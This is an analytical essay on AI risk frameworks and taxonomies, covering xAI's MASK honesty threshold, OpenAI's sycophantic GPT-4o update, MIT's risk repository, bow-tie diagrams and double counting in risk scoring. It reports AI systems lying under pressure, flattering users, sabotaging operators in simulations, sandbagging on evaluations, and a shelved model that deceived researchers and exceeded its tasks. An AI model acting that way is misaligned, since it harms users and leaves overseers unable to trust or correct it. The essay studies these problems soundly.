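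MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Evaluators give the model a reason to lie and record its answer, then ask about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a wrong answer that matches the model's belief does not count as a lie.

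xAI gave a reason for using such a measure. It considered scenarios of losing control speculative and hard to specify, so it measured tendencies that might make them more likely, including deception. The chain would run roughly as follows: a model that lies under pressure may also lie to its developers, who then fail to notice that it is pursuing something they don't want, and so fail to stop it before it does damage. Each step is plausible, but the score gives evidence only about the first.

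Two models might both exaggerate a product's merits when a company tells them to sell it, and so lie on 30% of a benchmark's questions. One of them might also lie whenever an engineer asks whether it has switched off its monitoring. That model would be far more dangerous, but both would get the same score unless the benchmark included questions like the engineer's.

The limit was also easy to meet. The post *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which presented MASK in 2025, reports that models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure, and most of that range was within xAI's limit. Telling models to be honest improved their honesty by about 12%. xAI gives its models such an instruction. This may be good practice, but it means a better score need not reflect a change in how the model behaves without the instruction.

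Critics objected as soon as the limit appeared in 2025. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes a disaster. An update to the post reports that xAI soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first reason is sound, since a weak model can do little harm however much it lies, but it implies that the limit should have depended on capability from the start. The second is less convincing, because a coding agent acts on real computer systems, while a general assistant often only produces text.

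Grok 4.20, which xAI released in 2026, had a dishonesty rate of 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI suggests that the improvement may come from better instruction following. It also reports that following system prompts better made the model more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. In tests with such prompts, the violation rate rose from 16% for Grok 4 to 32% for Grok 4.20. Better instruction following may therefore have improved the score used as a proxy for one risk while raising a failure rate relevant to another.

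The system card also reports on sabotage, which is a step towards loss of control and so gives more direct evidence of that risk than the honesty score does. In simulated scenarios, xAI tested whether the model would take unprompted action against the people it worked for. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 12% for Grok 4. These results come only from simulations, and some involved operators who were doing something seriously harmful, such as deliberately flooding a village.

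xAI's framework of June 2026 no longer includes the MASK limit. For loss of control, it refers to tests of behaviour, simulated deployments in closed environments and monitoring after release. This is a broader set of evidence, although outsiders can no longer check a model against that published number.

Meta uses MASK in a more defensible way, although its example threshold may be more lenient than xAI's old rule. The threshold is a score of at least 40%, which would let a model lie 60% of the time if the score is the share of honest answers. Meta applies this criterion to models that have already shown certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. It combines the score with a limit on a second test of misaligned behaviour and with other evidence. Meta therefore uses the honesty score for a narrower purpose, to assess whether a model that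 could cause trouble also tends to deceive people.

### Risks and their sources in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which helps companies comply with the AI Act, separates these things more clearly. Its safety and security chapter lists systemic risks separately from their sources, which include a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools or reaching the internet).

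xAI now takes its four domains of risk from the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes them as pathways through which harm may arise to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On this scheme a MASK score is evidence about a propensity, the propensity is one source of the risk of losing control, and the harm comes later still. A company that followed the scheme would have to explain how each leads to the next.

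Separating affordances from capabilities helps companies notice changes in risk. When OpenAI cut off Astra's research environment from the internet, the model remained as skilled as before but could reach fewer systems. A company that tracked only capabilities would miss this reduction in risk, and would also miss the increase when somebody gives an old model access to a bank account.

Guide 51 would class the injuries that result from the four risks as harm, not the risks themselves. Cyberattacks and manipulation are things people might do with a model, and loss of control is a condition in which nobody can reliably direct or stop the model. The Code's lists still make it clear that capabilities are included because of what they may lead to, whereas NIST's framework does not make this obvious for its seven characteristics.

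The Code has also influenced documents other than xAI's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, shows how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

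### A flattering update and a shelved model

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said its pre-launch tests had not included one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI had published the current version of its Preparedness Framework earlier that month. Sycophancy is not among the three capabilities it tracks or the five further categories it researches. The omission fits OpenAI's criteria, which concern harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, because sycophancy was unlikely to cause harm on that scale. The company says that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms, so the gap was in that other work. Still, the case shows that a capability threshold does not detect bad behaviour of this kind, since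 a model can become more sycophantic without becoming more capable.

A launch test would also measure a property, but some tests of sycophancy are closer to harm than others. xAI reports results from three such tests for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. The share of answers that the model changed when a user suggested a wrong one fell from 7% to 4%. The share of paired conversations in which its answers shifted with the user's stated beliefs went from 36% to 35%. The rate at which it confirmed users' delusions fell from 4% to 2%. This last measure is the closest to harm, because someone whose delusion is confirmed may act on it. xAI reports the first two under loss of control, although it lists sycophancy as an example of a tendency that could cause *non-catastrophic* harm.

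In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

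OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, although the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. So a dangerous capability led to a release with more safeguards, while bad behaviour prevented a release. This difference is sensible because filters and access rules can keep many criminals away from a capable model, but offer less protection against a model that deceives the people who run those safeguards.

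The capability thresholds do not explain the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework places deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of its research categories. OpenAI's suggested response there is to make sure its safeguards can withstand the behaviour, and it does not mention cancellation. By August 2026 the company had concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework, with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In November it included alignment tests in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account of internal deployment.

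Nobody can say what harm cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra prevented. If the model would have deleted a company's records while trying to finish a task, the cancellation saved those records, but no incident report will record that. The downside, a missing product, is much easier to see.

### The defence from rare harms

Companies have a good reason to track properties even though properties are not harms. The hospital with the triage model can count the 20 patients the model misses each year, change something and count again. An AI company cannot do this with pandemics, because even one would be too many and years without one would reveal little about the risk.

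Suppose that a company has released 20 powerful models without a catastrophe. Even if each release had had a 14% chance of causing one, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore can't rule out a danger that hardly anyone would accept. To lower the figure from 14% to 1%, the company would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed completely by then. OpenAI makes the same argument without numbers. It says that past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before it has happened.

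Warning of a disaster must come from evidence about capabilities or behaviour, before the harm occurs. Capability tests are most useful for this when they measure something the disaster requires. For example, if an attack requires finding flaws in well-defended software, a model that cannot find them cannot contribute to the attack in that way. Meta designs its first round of tests on this principle, to establish that a risk is absent. A high score on such a test doesn't show that harm will follow.

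A low test score rules out a capability only if the test finds everything the model can do, and a model may hide some of its ability. OpenAI's research categories include "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than in real use, and Meta tests whether models can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of audits that it might be in a test, and warned that the model could also notice without mentioning it.

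A model's behaviour is a weaker warning of harm than its capabilities. A model that lies on 70% of MASK's questions may be too weak to cause a disaster, while one that lies on 5% may lie on the few occasions when it matters most. Tests of behaviour are still useful, as the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but a company that relies on them needs to consider what kind of lies the model tells and what it could do with them.

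The defence also doesn't cover harms common enough to count. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI released the flattering update, so a harm to one user in 100,000 would have affected thousands of people. OpenAI could reasonably test for sycophancy before a launch and look for harmed users afterwards, for instance by following up complaints from users the model had encouraged to stop taking their medicine.

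## Risk catalogues: missing safeguards recorded as risks, and attempts to separate them

OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not include one for sycophancy. Any organisation with a short list of dangers can miss one, and people compile risk catalogues to prevent such gaps. But many catalogues also record missing safeguards, such as a lack of transparency, as risks. Several groups have tried to fix this by separating causes from harms.

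The best-known catalogue is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, describes it as the natural reference point for more specialised taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Risk Repository* that the database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents by governments, companies and academics.

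### MIT's two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues classify each risk twice. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for all three. Their Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as "privacy and security" and "misinformation", divided into 24 subdomains. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam emails, for example, the cause is human, the outcome is intentional, the timing is after deployment, and the subdomain is fraud.

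The Domain Taxonomy includes properties and missing controls as well as harms, although Slattery and colleagues say that it covers the harms that follow a risk and that the Causal Taxonomy covers what comes before. The seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, and lack of transparency or interpretability, which are all properties. The sixth puts environmental harm beside governance failure, which is mostly a missing control.

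The causes in the Domain Taxonomy came from the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. They started with six areas of risk from a 2022 paper on language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of which named harms or misuses, and tried to sort a sample of risks into them. The risks that most often did not fit concerned system failures, security vulnerabilities, competition between developers and weak governance, so Slattery and colleagues added categories for these. They also chose to record each risk as the source document presented it, which preserved any confusion in the source.

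Taxonomies that list only harms show that little of the seventh domain consists of harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out causes. When Slattery and colleagues coded it, they found entries for six of their domains and none for the seventh. They found the same for a 2023 taxonomy of sociotechnical harms by Renee Shelby and colleagues.

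### The entry for lack of transparency

Slattery and colleagues found "lack of transparency or interpretability" in 30% of the documents, although it accounts for only 3% of the risks. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents. They define lack of transparency or interpretability as difficulty understanding or explaining how AI systems make decisions, which can lead to mistrust, trouble enforcing rules or holding people accountable, and errors that nobody can find and correct.

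The definition therefore describes a risk source, and most of its consequences could hurt people only indirectly. Mistrust may even be useful. If the nurses distrust an inaccurate triage model, they will check more of its scores.

A longer description gives three reasons for opacity: the mathematics is complicated, the training data is vast, and companies keep their methods secret. These need different remedies, since publishing a document can end a company's secrecy but can't make a neural network simple.

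Slattery and colleagues attributed 51% of the transparency risks to a decision or action by an AI system and only 20% to humans, and they coded none as intentional. This is odd, because a model does not decide to be opaque, and a company that hides its algorithm usually does so on purpose. They coded each risk as the original document presented it, so these figures are better evidence of how people write about opacity than of what causes it.

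The coding sometimes also loses information about an item's role. According to the summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025), André Steimers and Moritz Schneider classified transparency and explainability in a 2022 paper as a *source* of risk that influences a system's reliability and robustness. The database lists this source as a risk in the subdomain for lack of transparency, beside risks from documents that don't describe what opacity leads to.

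NIST's Generative AI Profile has an entry in the same subdomain, although none of its twelve risks is called a lack of transparency. The entry presumably comes from the risk "value chain and component integration", in which companies cannot see what their suppliers have built.

### Transparency returns as a control

In December 2025, several of the same researchers published a companion taxonomy of controls. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories:

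| Category | Mitigations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Documentation of the system |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protection of the model against theft |

They could not classify the other 16 mitigations, which included "safety culture" and "avoiding hype". All 13 documents contained mitigations in the transparency category, which covers disclosing risks, reporting incidents, giving outside researchers access, and letting users request explanations.

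As with ISO's lists, a lack of transparency can appear as a risk and documentation as a control without contradiction. But an organisation that matches one list with the other can answer "lack of transparency" with "publish documentation" and consider the risk closed without naming a harm. Documentation may not even address the risk, because most of the mitigations in this category concern what an organisation discloses, while the risk concerns how a system reaches its decisions.

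Saeri and colleagues say a critical next step is to map each control to the risks it reduces. They tried grouping controls by risk, but could place more of them when they grouped them by both the stage of a system's life and whether they target the technology or people's behaviour. One likely reason is that a control such as incident reporting serves many purposes.

Much of the material for a map between mitigations and risks may already exist. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, and two do so implicitly. The other four supply only 71 of the 831 mitigations. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) instead extends the taxonomy with measures that people took after real incidents, which ties each added control to something that went wrong.

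*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also classifies risks and mitigations separately, in a study of 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers have tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. The two fields overlap significantly in their concern with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. This may help explain why so many lists include transparency, since people who disagree about which harms matter most can still agree on a means that might reduce all of them.

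### IBM, China and Microsoft

IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, list its five categories as training data, inference (the stage when a model is in use), output, non-technical matters and agents. Slattery and colleagues found that the Atlas includes lack of transparency or interpretability as a risk. Sorting by origin suits this item well because opacity is a source of harm, but it suits harms themselves less well because the same injury can come from bad training data or a careless user.

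MIT's researchers found a similar entry in China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260. Leone de Castris used the same framework, along with three others, to build his table for the Turing Institute, but he gave the item a different role than MIT's researchers did, listing lack of explainability as a risk source.

Microsoft's guidance on harms modelling, which helps product teams think about the damage a technology could do, mostly lists actual harms. Abercrombie and colleagues find that it covers five of their own nine types of harm: physical, psychological, environmental, political and economic, and human rights. The entry "Inadequate fail-safes", which Pownall and Kanayama criticised, is out of place in the list because it is a missing control. A product team can still use the entry as a prompt to ask who gets hurt if a fail-safe does not work, but a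 researcher counting harms cannot use it.

### How well the criticisms hold up

Gipiškis and colleagues criticise MIT's repository because its two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect. Their example is the seventh domain, which remains in the March 2026 version. The fourth domain, "malicious actors and misuse", is at least as good an example, because its name describes who acts and why, which the Causal Taxonomy already records. Slattery and colleagues coded between 82% and 89% of the risks in each of this domain's three subdomains as intentional.

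The taxonomy classifies a falsehood by its cause. If a chatbot invents a story about a polluted reservoir, the story goes in the third domain, misinformation. If a foreign government uses the chatbot to spread the same story, it goes in the fourth, even if the same people believe it and the same panic follows. This is useful for choosing a response, but it puts the same harm in two domains.

Pownall and Kanayama complain instead that writers confuse risks with harms. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind paper on language models that uses the two words interchangeably. They do not name the paper, but it is probably one by Weidinger and colleagues. Slattery and colleagues reproduce the 2022 version, whose "risk areas" include "misinformation harms" and "information hazards". That version also labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In Pownall and Kanayama's terms, an observed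 risk is a harm, so their criticism of the wording is fair. But the labels also separate what has happened from what might happen, which is the distinction Pownall and Kanayama want.

Their objection to Critch and Russell listing security breaches as a type of harm, alongside monetary loss, doesn't apply to most of that paper. Abercrombie, Pownall and colleagues say that Critch and Russell based their taxonomy on fault tree analysis, a method that works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its causes. The paper's structure therefore depends on separating causes from outcomes.

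Pownall and Kanayama also object that the International AI Safety Report, a review for the 2025 Paris summit on AI, called Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy of harms a taxonomy of hazards. The mistake is understandable, because the taxonomy defines harms to human rights as the "use or misuse of a technology system" in a way that compromises those rights. That definition starts with an action rather than a loss. The taxonomy also lets people mark a harm as "potential", and Pownall and Kanayama would call a potential harm a risk.

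The remedies that Pownall and Kanayama propose are also a mixed list. They ask businesses to audit systems for bias, ensure explainability, and mitigate risks from misinformation and job losses. Explainability belongs in a list of remedies, but they present it as a way of taking responsibility for present-day harms without saying which harm it would reduce.

### Separate lists for causes and harms

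*Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation* notes that taxonomies of AI's effects on society rarely define a model of how harms arise. The proposed fixes all provide at least part of such a model.

Gipiškis and colleagues do it with two separate taxonomies. The one for harms distinguishes damage from an AI system's outputs and actions, such as discrimination, from side effects of building and running AI, such as pollution from making the hardware. The one for risk sources describes each source along five dimensions:

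- intent: whether someone means to cause the outcome
- entity: whether a human, an AI system or both trigger it
- failure dynamics: whether one part fails or the parts interact badly
- technical attributes: whether the AI is too capable or not capable enough
- stage: whether the risk emerges before or after deployment

The dimensions help people choose controls. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that companies check customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse of riskier models, and build in human oversight where an AI system acts on its own.

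Their list of harms still includes some causes, such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and automated decision-making. An autonomous weapon, for example, hurts nobody if it is never used. Opacity does not fit any of the five dimensions. They mention it only as something that can make it hard to identify the technical failure behind a risk, which is close to its role in the hospital.

Leone de Castris puts sources and hazards in one table but links them as groups, so the table doesn't show which source leads to which hazard. The row for "algorithm and model" has six sources and eight hazards, which makes 48 possible pairs. Lack of explainability could plausibly lead to lack of accountability, for example, but not to an information leak. The surrounding text explains some of the links, but someone who copies only the table into a risk register loses those explanations.

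The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has one taxonomy for harms and another for the technological and process factors that produce an incident, much as the OECD uses separate fields. This works well for past events, because an incident report connects the cause with the harm. A catalogue of future risks has no such report, so its authors must state the connection.

### AIRO: links that software can search

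AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, can be used to record those connections. In computing, an ontology defines types of things and the possible relations between them. Golpayegani and colleagues based AIRO mainly on the EU's AI Act and used ISO's standards on AI and risk management to help interpret it. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies lists of terms. Both are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared resource that previously covered only data protection.

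The relations are what distinguish an ontology from a long list. Golpayegani and colleagues note that one so-called ontology of AI has 444 concepts but no way to express how they are related. With typed links, the hospital could record its triage model in a form like this:

opacity → (contributes to) → unnoticed wrong score → (leads to) → delayed treatment

second reader → (reduces) → unnoticed wrong score

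A program could then search the records for controls with no linked harm and harms with no linked control. This would reveal a documentation project whose purpose nobody had stated. But the search cannot verify that a link is true. If an employee enters "documentation reduces delayed treatment" only because the form requires an entry, the record will look complete.

General links can also be wrong for a particular use of AI. *Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation* argues that existing taxonomies are inherently limited because effects on society depend on the application and context. Golpayegani and colleagues partly address this by having AIRO describe each use of AI along with its risks. The hospital can then record that opacity matters for triage without implying that it matters for the software that orders bandages.

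### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers have a simpler tool for the same job, the bow-tie diagram, which is common in industries such as oil and chemicals. It has one event in the middle, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. An analyst draws it in five steps:

1. Choose the event, usually the moment when people lose control of a danger but nobody is hurt yet.
2. List on the left what could cause it.
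3. List on the right what could follow from it, including the harms.
4. Place each control on the line that it interrupts. Controls on the left prevent the event, and controls on the right limit the damage.
5. Note what could weaken each control.

For the hospital, the event could be "the model scores a seriously ill patient too low". A gap in the training data and a mistyped blood pressure are causes. The controls on the left are tests on past patients and a form that rejects impossible readings. On the right, the harms are injury and death, and the controls are the nurse who questions the score, the second reader, and the team that watches the waiting room.

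Opacity belongs at step five, because it weakens the nurse's check. It is not one of the causes, since it does not make the model give a wrong score. Placing it at step five is more precise than listing "lack of explainability" in a catalogue, because it specifies which control opacity affects.

The hospital can then follow its 50 wrong scores through the controls. Nurses miss 40% of them. If the second reader misses half of those that remain, and the waiting-room team misses 60% of the rest, the hospital fails six patients:

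50 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6

The same diagram can understate the risk if the controls share a weakness. If the patient's notes are misleading, the nurse and the second reader may both make the same mistake, so the second reader would miss more than half of the errors that reach them.

### Four awkward items

Misinformation, bias, security breaches and safeguards that create new risks are all hard to classify. The table compares how three of the schemes deal with them.

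| Item | MIT's Domain Taxonomy | Gipiškis and colleagues | Bow-tie diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A domain of its own | A societal harm; false output is also a technical attribute | False output on the left, a false belief in the middle, injury or loss on the right |
| Bias | Part of discrimination and toxicity | "Discrimination and bias" is a harm; biased training data is a risk source | Biased data on the left, unfair scores in the middle, lost jobs or loans on the right |
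| Security breach | Part of privacy and security | Cyberattacks are a harm | The event in the middle |
| Safeguard that creates a risk | No subdomain of its own | Can be both a measure and a risk source | A control in one diagram and a cause in another |

Slattery and colleagues describe misinformation as a chain in which a system produces a falsehood, someone believes it and acts on it, and that person comes to harm. In a bow-tie diagram, the middle event could be a patient believing a chatbot's claim that two medicines are safe to take together. Better training data would act before that event, on the left, and a pharmacist's check after it, on the right. Gipiškis and colleagues note that producing falsehoods could count as a capability for fiction or an inadequacy in telling the truth. That choice matters less in the diagram, because the falsehood is on the left either way. The diagram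 is less helpful if, as Slattery and colleagues say, false beliefs undermine people's autonomy, because some of the harm then occurs at the middle event.

Bias is easier because the word refers to different things that an analyst can list separately. Gipiškis and colleagues are right to include it in both of their taxonomies. A hospital trust that recruits with an AI system could correct the system's training data and also let rejected applicants appeal. The appeal would help some applicants even if the data stayed biased.

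A security breach can be both an event that leads to harm and a harm in itself. When criminals break into a hospital's computers, any financial loss comes later, if they demand a ransom or shut down the wards. But patients lose their privacy as soon as a stranger reads their notes. Pownall and Kanayama are therefore right to distinguish a breach from monetary loss, but an analyst who always treats a breach only as an event will miss the patients' loss of privacy. It is better to record "break-in" and "stranger reads psychiatric notes" as separate items.

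The hospital's second reader is a safeguard that creates a new risk. In the diagram for wrong scores, the second reader is a control that cuts the number of errors reaching the waiting room from 20 to 10. In a second diagram, where the event is "no doctor is free to treat a patient", the time clinicians spend rereading scores is a cause. If rereading delays treatment for four patients who are just as ill, the second reader is still worth having, but less so than the first diagram suggests. If it delays treatment for 15, the hospital should find another control. The hospital could not learn this from MIT's mitigation taxonomy, which, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, does not cover how well controls work, what they cost or how they interact.

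### Where the analyst draws the boundary

The event in the middle of a bow-tie depends on whose system the analyst is studying. If attackers break into the company that supplies the triage model, the break-in is the event for the company, and the loss of service to its customers is a consequence. For the hospital, the loss of service is a cause, and the event is that nurses have no scores on a busy night. For the regional ambulance service, the closure of that hospital's emergency department is a cause of longer journeys. Each consequence in one diagram becomes a cause in the next, as Avižienis and colleagues described a component's failure as a fault in the larger system.

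Some dangers are visible only when an analyst draws the system boundary widely enough. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief collapse in share prices caused partly by interactions between trading algorithms. Each algorithm was working as intended, so a separate list of faults for each one could have been empty, and an analyst had to examine the market as a whole to see the failure.

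The same item can be a harm or a control, depending on where the boundary is drawn. Leone de Castris counts fines among the costs that AI can impose on an organisation. A fine is a harm on the right of a company's own diagram, but the threat of a fine is a control on the left of a diagram of dangers to the public, because it encourages companies to be careful. A company that worked only from its own diagram might try to reduce its fines by hiring better lawyers, which would not make the public safer.

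A catalogue therefore cannot give an item one role that is correct for every user, but its compilers can state whose losses it counts and which system it covers.

### The case for overlapping checklists

Gipiškis and colleagues think it is more important for a list to be complete than well organised. They proposed the separate taxonomies only as an example, in an appendix, and sorted their main catalogue loosely by theme. They argue that safety engineering assumes people make mistakes, and that going through a checklist makes people less likely to overlook something. Someone who doesn't think of a danger under "model evaluation" may think of it under "cybersecurity".

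Overlap can help a great deal. If a team misses a given danger one time in five when it goes through a list of causes, and also one time in five when it goes through a list of harms, it misses the danger on both lists only one time in 25:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The real gain is smaller, because a team that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably miss the danger both times. But existing lists are so incomplete that even a modest gain is worthwhile. The documents in MIT's repository cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% mention the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, which is how the Flash Crash happened. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue covers 20, more than any other document, even though they do not call its structure a taxonomy.

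A missing safeguard is a reasonable entry on such a checklist. "Lack of transparency" is not a harm, but it may prompt a developer to ask the useful question of who would notice if the model went wrong. For this purpose, duplicate entries only add a few minutes of reading.

Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. They also suggest that organisations could use the taxonomies to inform how they allocate resources, and could demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. The last two uses require some idea of how much each item matters, but they acknowledge that the repository does not record how likely or severe its risks are.

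## What mixed lists do to priorities

An organisation with no figures for how much each item on a list matters may weight all the items equally. If the list includes both ends and the means to them, equal weights can favour a project that helps fewer people. Decision analysts call the main error double counting and have a simple rule for avoiding it.

### Keeney's rule

Keeney (1992), in *Value-focused thinking*, argues that people should base a decision on the bottom-line objectives that are their reason for making it. He later summarised the method for oil and gas engineers in a column also called *Value-Focused Thinking*. The method separates fundamental objectives from means objectives. Unlike Canca's instrumental principles, means objectives don't have to be interchangeable.

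Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Some of the company's objectives form a chain:

follow safety procedures → build the pipeline well → have fewer accidents → lose fewer lives and do less environmental damage

Fewer accidents also keep the pipeline running for more of the year, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. So one means can serve several ends. Keeney suggests finding the ends by asking of each item, "Why do I care about this value?"

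Keeney's rule is to leave means objectives out when comparing options. Suppose one pipeline design saves five lives by preventing accidents, and another saves five by routing the pipeline away from a town, which leaves accidents as frequent but less deadly. If the company awards points for both "fewer accidents" and "fewer deaths", the first design gets credit twice for saving five lives and the second only once.

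Means objectives are still useful earlier in the process. Keeney reports that people typically list only half of the values relevant to a decision, and that the ones they miss matter to them just as much as the ones they list. Keeney therefore recommends writing a long list, trying to double it, and asking what could improve performance on each item, whether it is a means or an end. A mixed list is fine for this purpose, but it causes trouble when somebody adds up the scores.

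### Two projects for the triage model

The figures in this example are invented. The hospital can afford one of two projects. Project A displays the reasons for each triage score and documents the model. Project B recalibrates the model so that its scores better match how ill patients in each group turn out to be, and pays for a second reader during the day.

The hospital's AI policy has five items, which it weights equally. Staff estimate how many points each project would gain on each item.

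| Item | Weight | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Transparency | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Accountability | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Safety | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| Non-discrimination | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Project A wins. But consider what happens to the 20 patients whom the hospital misses each year.

- With Project A, nurses notice 31 of the model's 50 errors instead of 30, so the hospital misses 19 patients.
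- With Project B, the model makes 40 errors. Nurses still overlook 40% of them, which leaves 16, and the second reader catches 5 of those. The hospital misses 11 patients.

Using the list leads to choosing Project A, which is the worse project. It averts one missed case, too few to earn a whole point for safety, while Project B averts nine.

It did so because the same screen and the same documents earn points under three headings. The total would be misleading even if Project A worked much better. Suppose it averted nine cases, as Project B did, and so gained two points for safety. It would then score 1.6, twice as much as Project B, for saving the same number of patients. Project A would get credit for those patients once under safety and three more times for the means of saving them.

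If missed cases are what matter, Project A should take priority over Project B only if it prevents more than nine of them. To prevent that many, nurses would have to notice at least 40 of the 50 errors. Even then, Project B might be the better choice because it also makes the model fairer.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides its headings, even if the projects stay the same. ISO combines transparency and explainability into one objective. If the hospital did the same and weighted the four remaining items equally, the projects would tie at 1.0. If it merged accountability into that item as well, Project B would win by 1.33 to 0.67.

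Unequal weights could correct the ranking, since Project B wins whenever the three means have less than half of the total weight. But to choose that weight sensibly, the hospital would need to know roughly how many missed cases a point of explainability prevents. It could then compare the projects by missed cases, without using points.

The estimate for safety should include the uncertainty about how many cases each project will avert. A manager might instead use explainability as a stand-in for the benefit, since nobody knows the number beforehand. But if staff think Project A has a one in four chance of averting 12 cases and will otherwise avert none, its expected benefit is three cases. That is a rough guess about patients, and a trial on one ward could improve it.

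### If the hospital owes patients an explanation

If the hospital decides that patients deserve to know why they waited, whether or not knowing affects their treatment, then explanation is partly a fundamental objective and should be on the list. It should appear only once, worded to specify who gets what, such as "patients who ask why they waited get an answer".

The hospital then has to decide how much these answers matter compared with missed cases. Keeney calls this a value tradeoff and insists that the amounts be specified, as in whether it is worth $30 million to reduce an offshore platform's yearly chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A weight of 20% on "explainability" doesn't specify any such amounts.

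If Project A would give answers to 400 patients a year who would otherwise get none, the comparison is between 400 answers and the eight additional missed cases that Project B averts:

400 answers ÷ 8 missed cases = 50 answers per missed case

Project A is better only if telling 50 patients why they waited is worth more than preventing one missed case of serious illness. Few hospitals would accept that trade, though it would be easier to accept if the harm were only a short delay with no lasting effects.

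The hospital may also be able to choose Project B and have a doctor explain the wait to anyone who asks, much as the employees of Buijsman's insurer can explain its refusals without explaining the model. If the law required an explanation, the hospital should treat that as a condition every project must meet, however many points it scores for safety.

### The same patients twice in a risk register

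A risk register can make the same error without any weights. In this invented register, the hospital records how many patients each risk could harm in a year:

| Entry | Patients a year |
|---|---|
| Triage model: nobody notices a wrong score | 20 |
| Triage model: lack of explainability | 20 |
| Prescribing software: nobody notices a dangerous combination of medicines | 30 |

The second row lists 20 patients because opacity could contribute to any of the 20 missed cases, but the first row already counts those patients. The triage model's entries therefore add up to 40, which makes it appear more dangerous than the prescribing software, even though the software harms 30 patients and the triage model harms 20.

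The register also makes progress look greater than it is. If the hospital carries out Project A and marks "lack of explainability" as resolved, the triage model's total falls from 40 to 19, but the number of patients it misses falls only from 20 to 19.

A better figure for the second row is the number of cases that explanations would avert, which is one. Even then, the hospital should not add the figures for different causes. If either an explanation or a second reader would have saved a patient, that patient counts under both "lack of explainability" and "no second reader". The total should include only the harms, and the causes can go in a separate column, as in *The Orange Book*.

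### What developers, researchers and incident reports list

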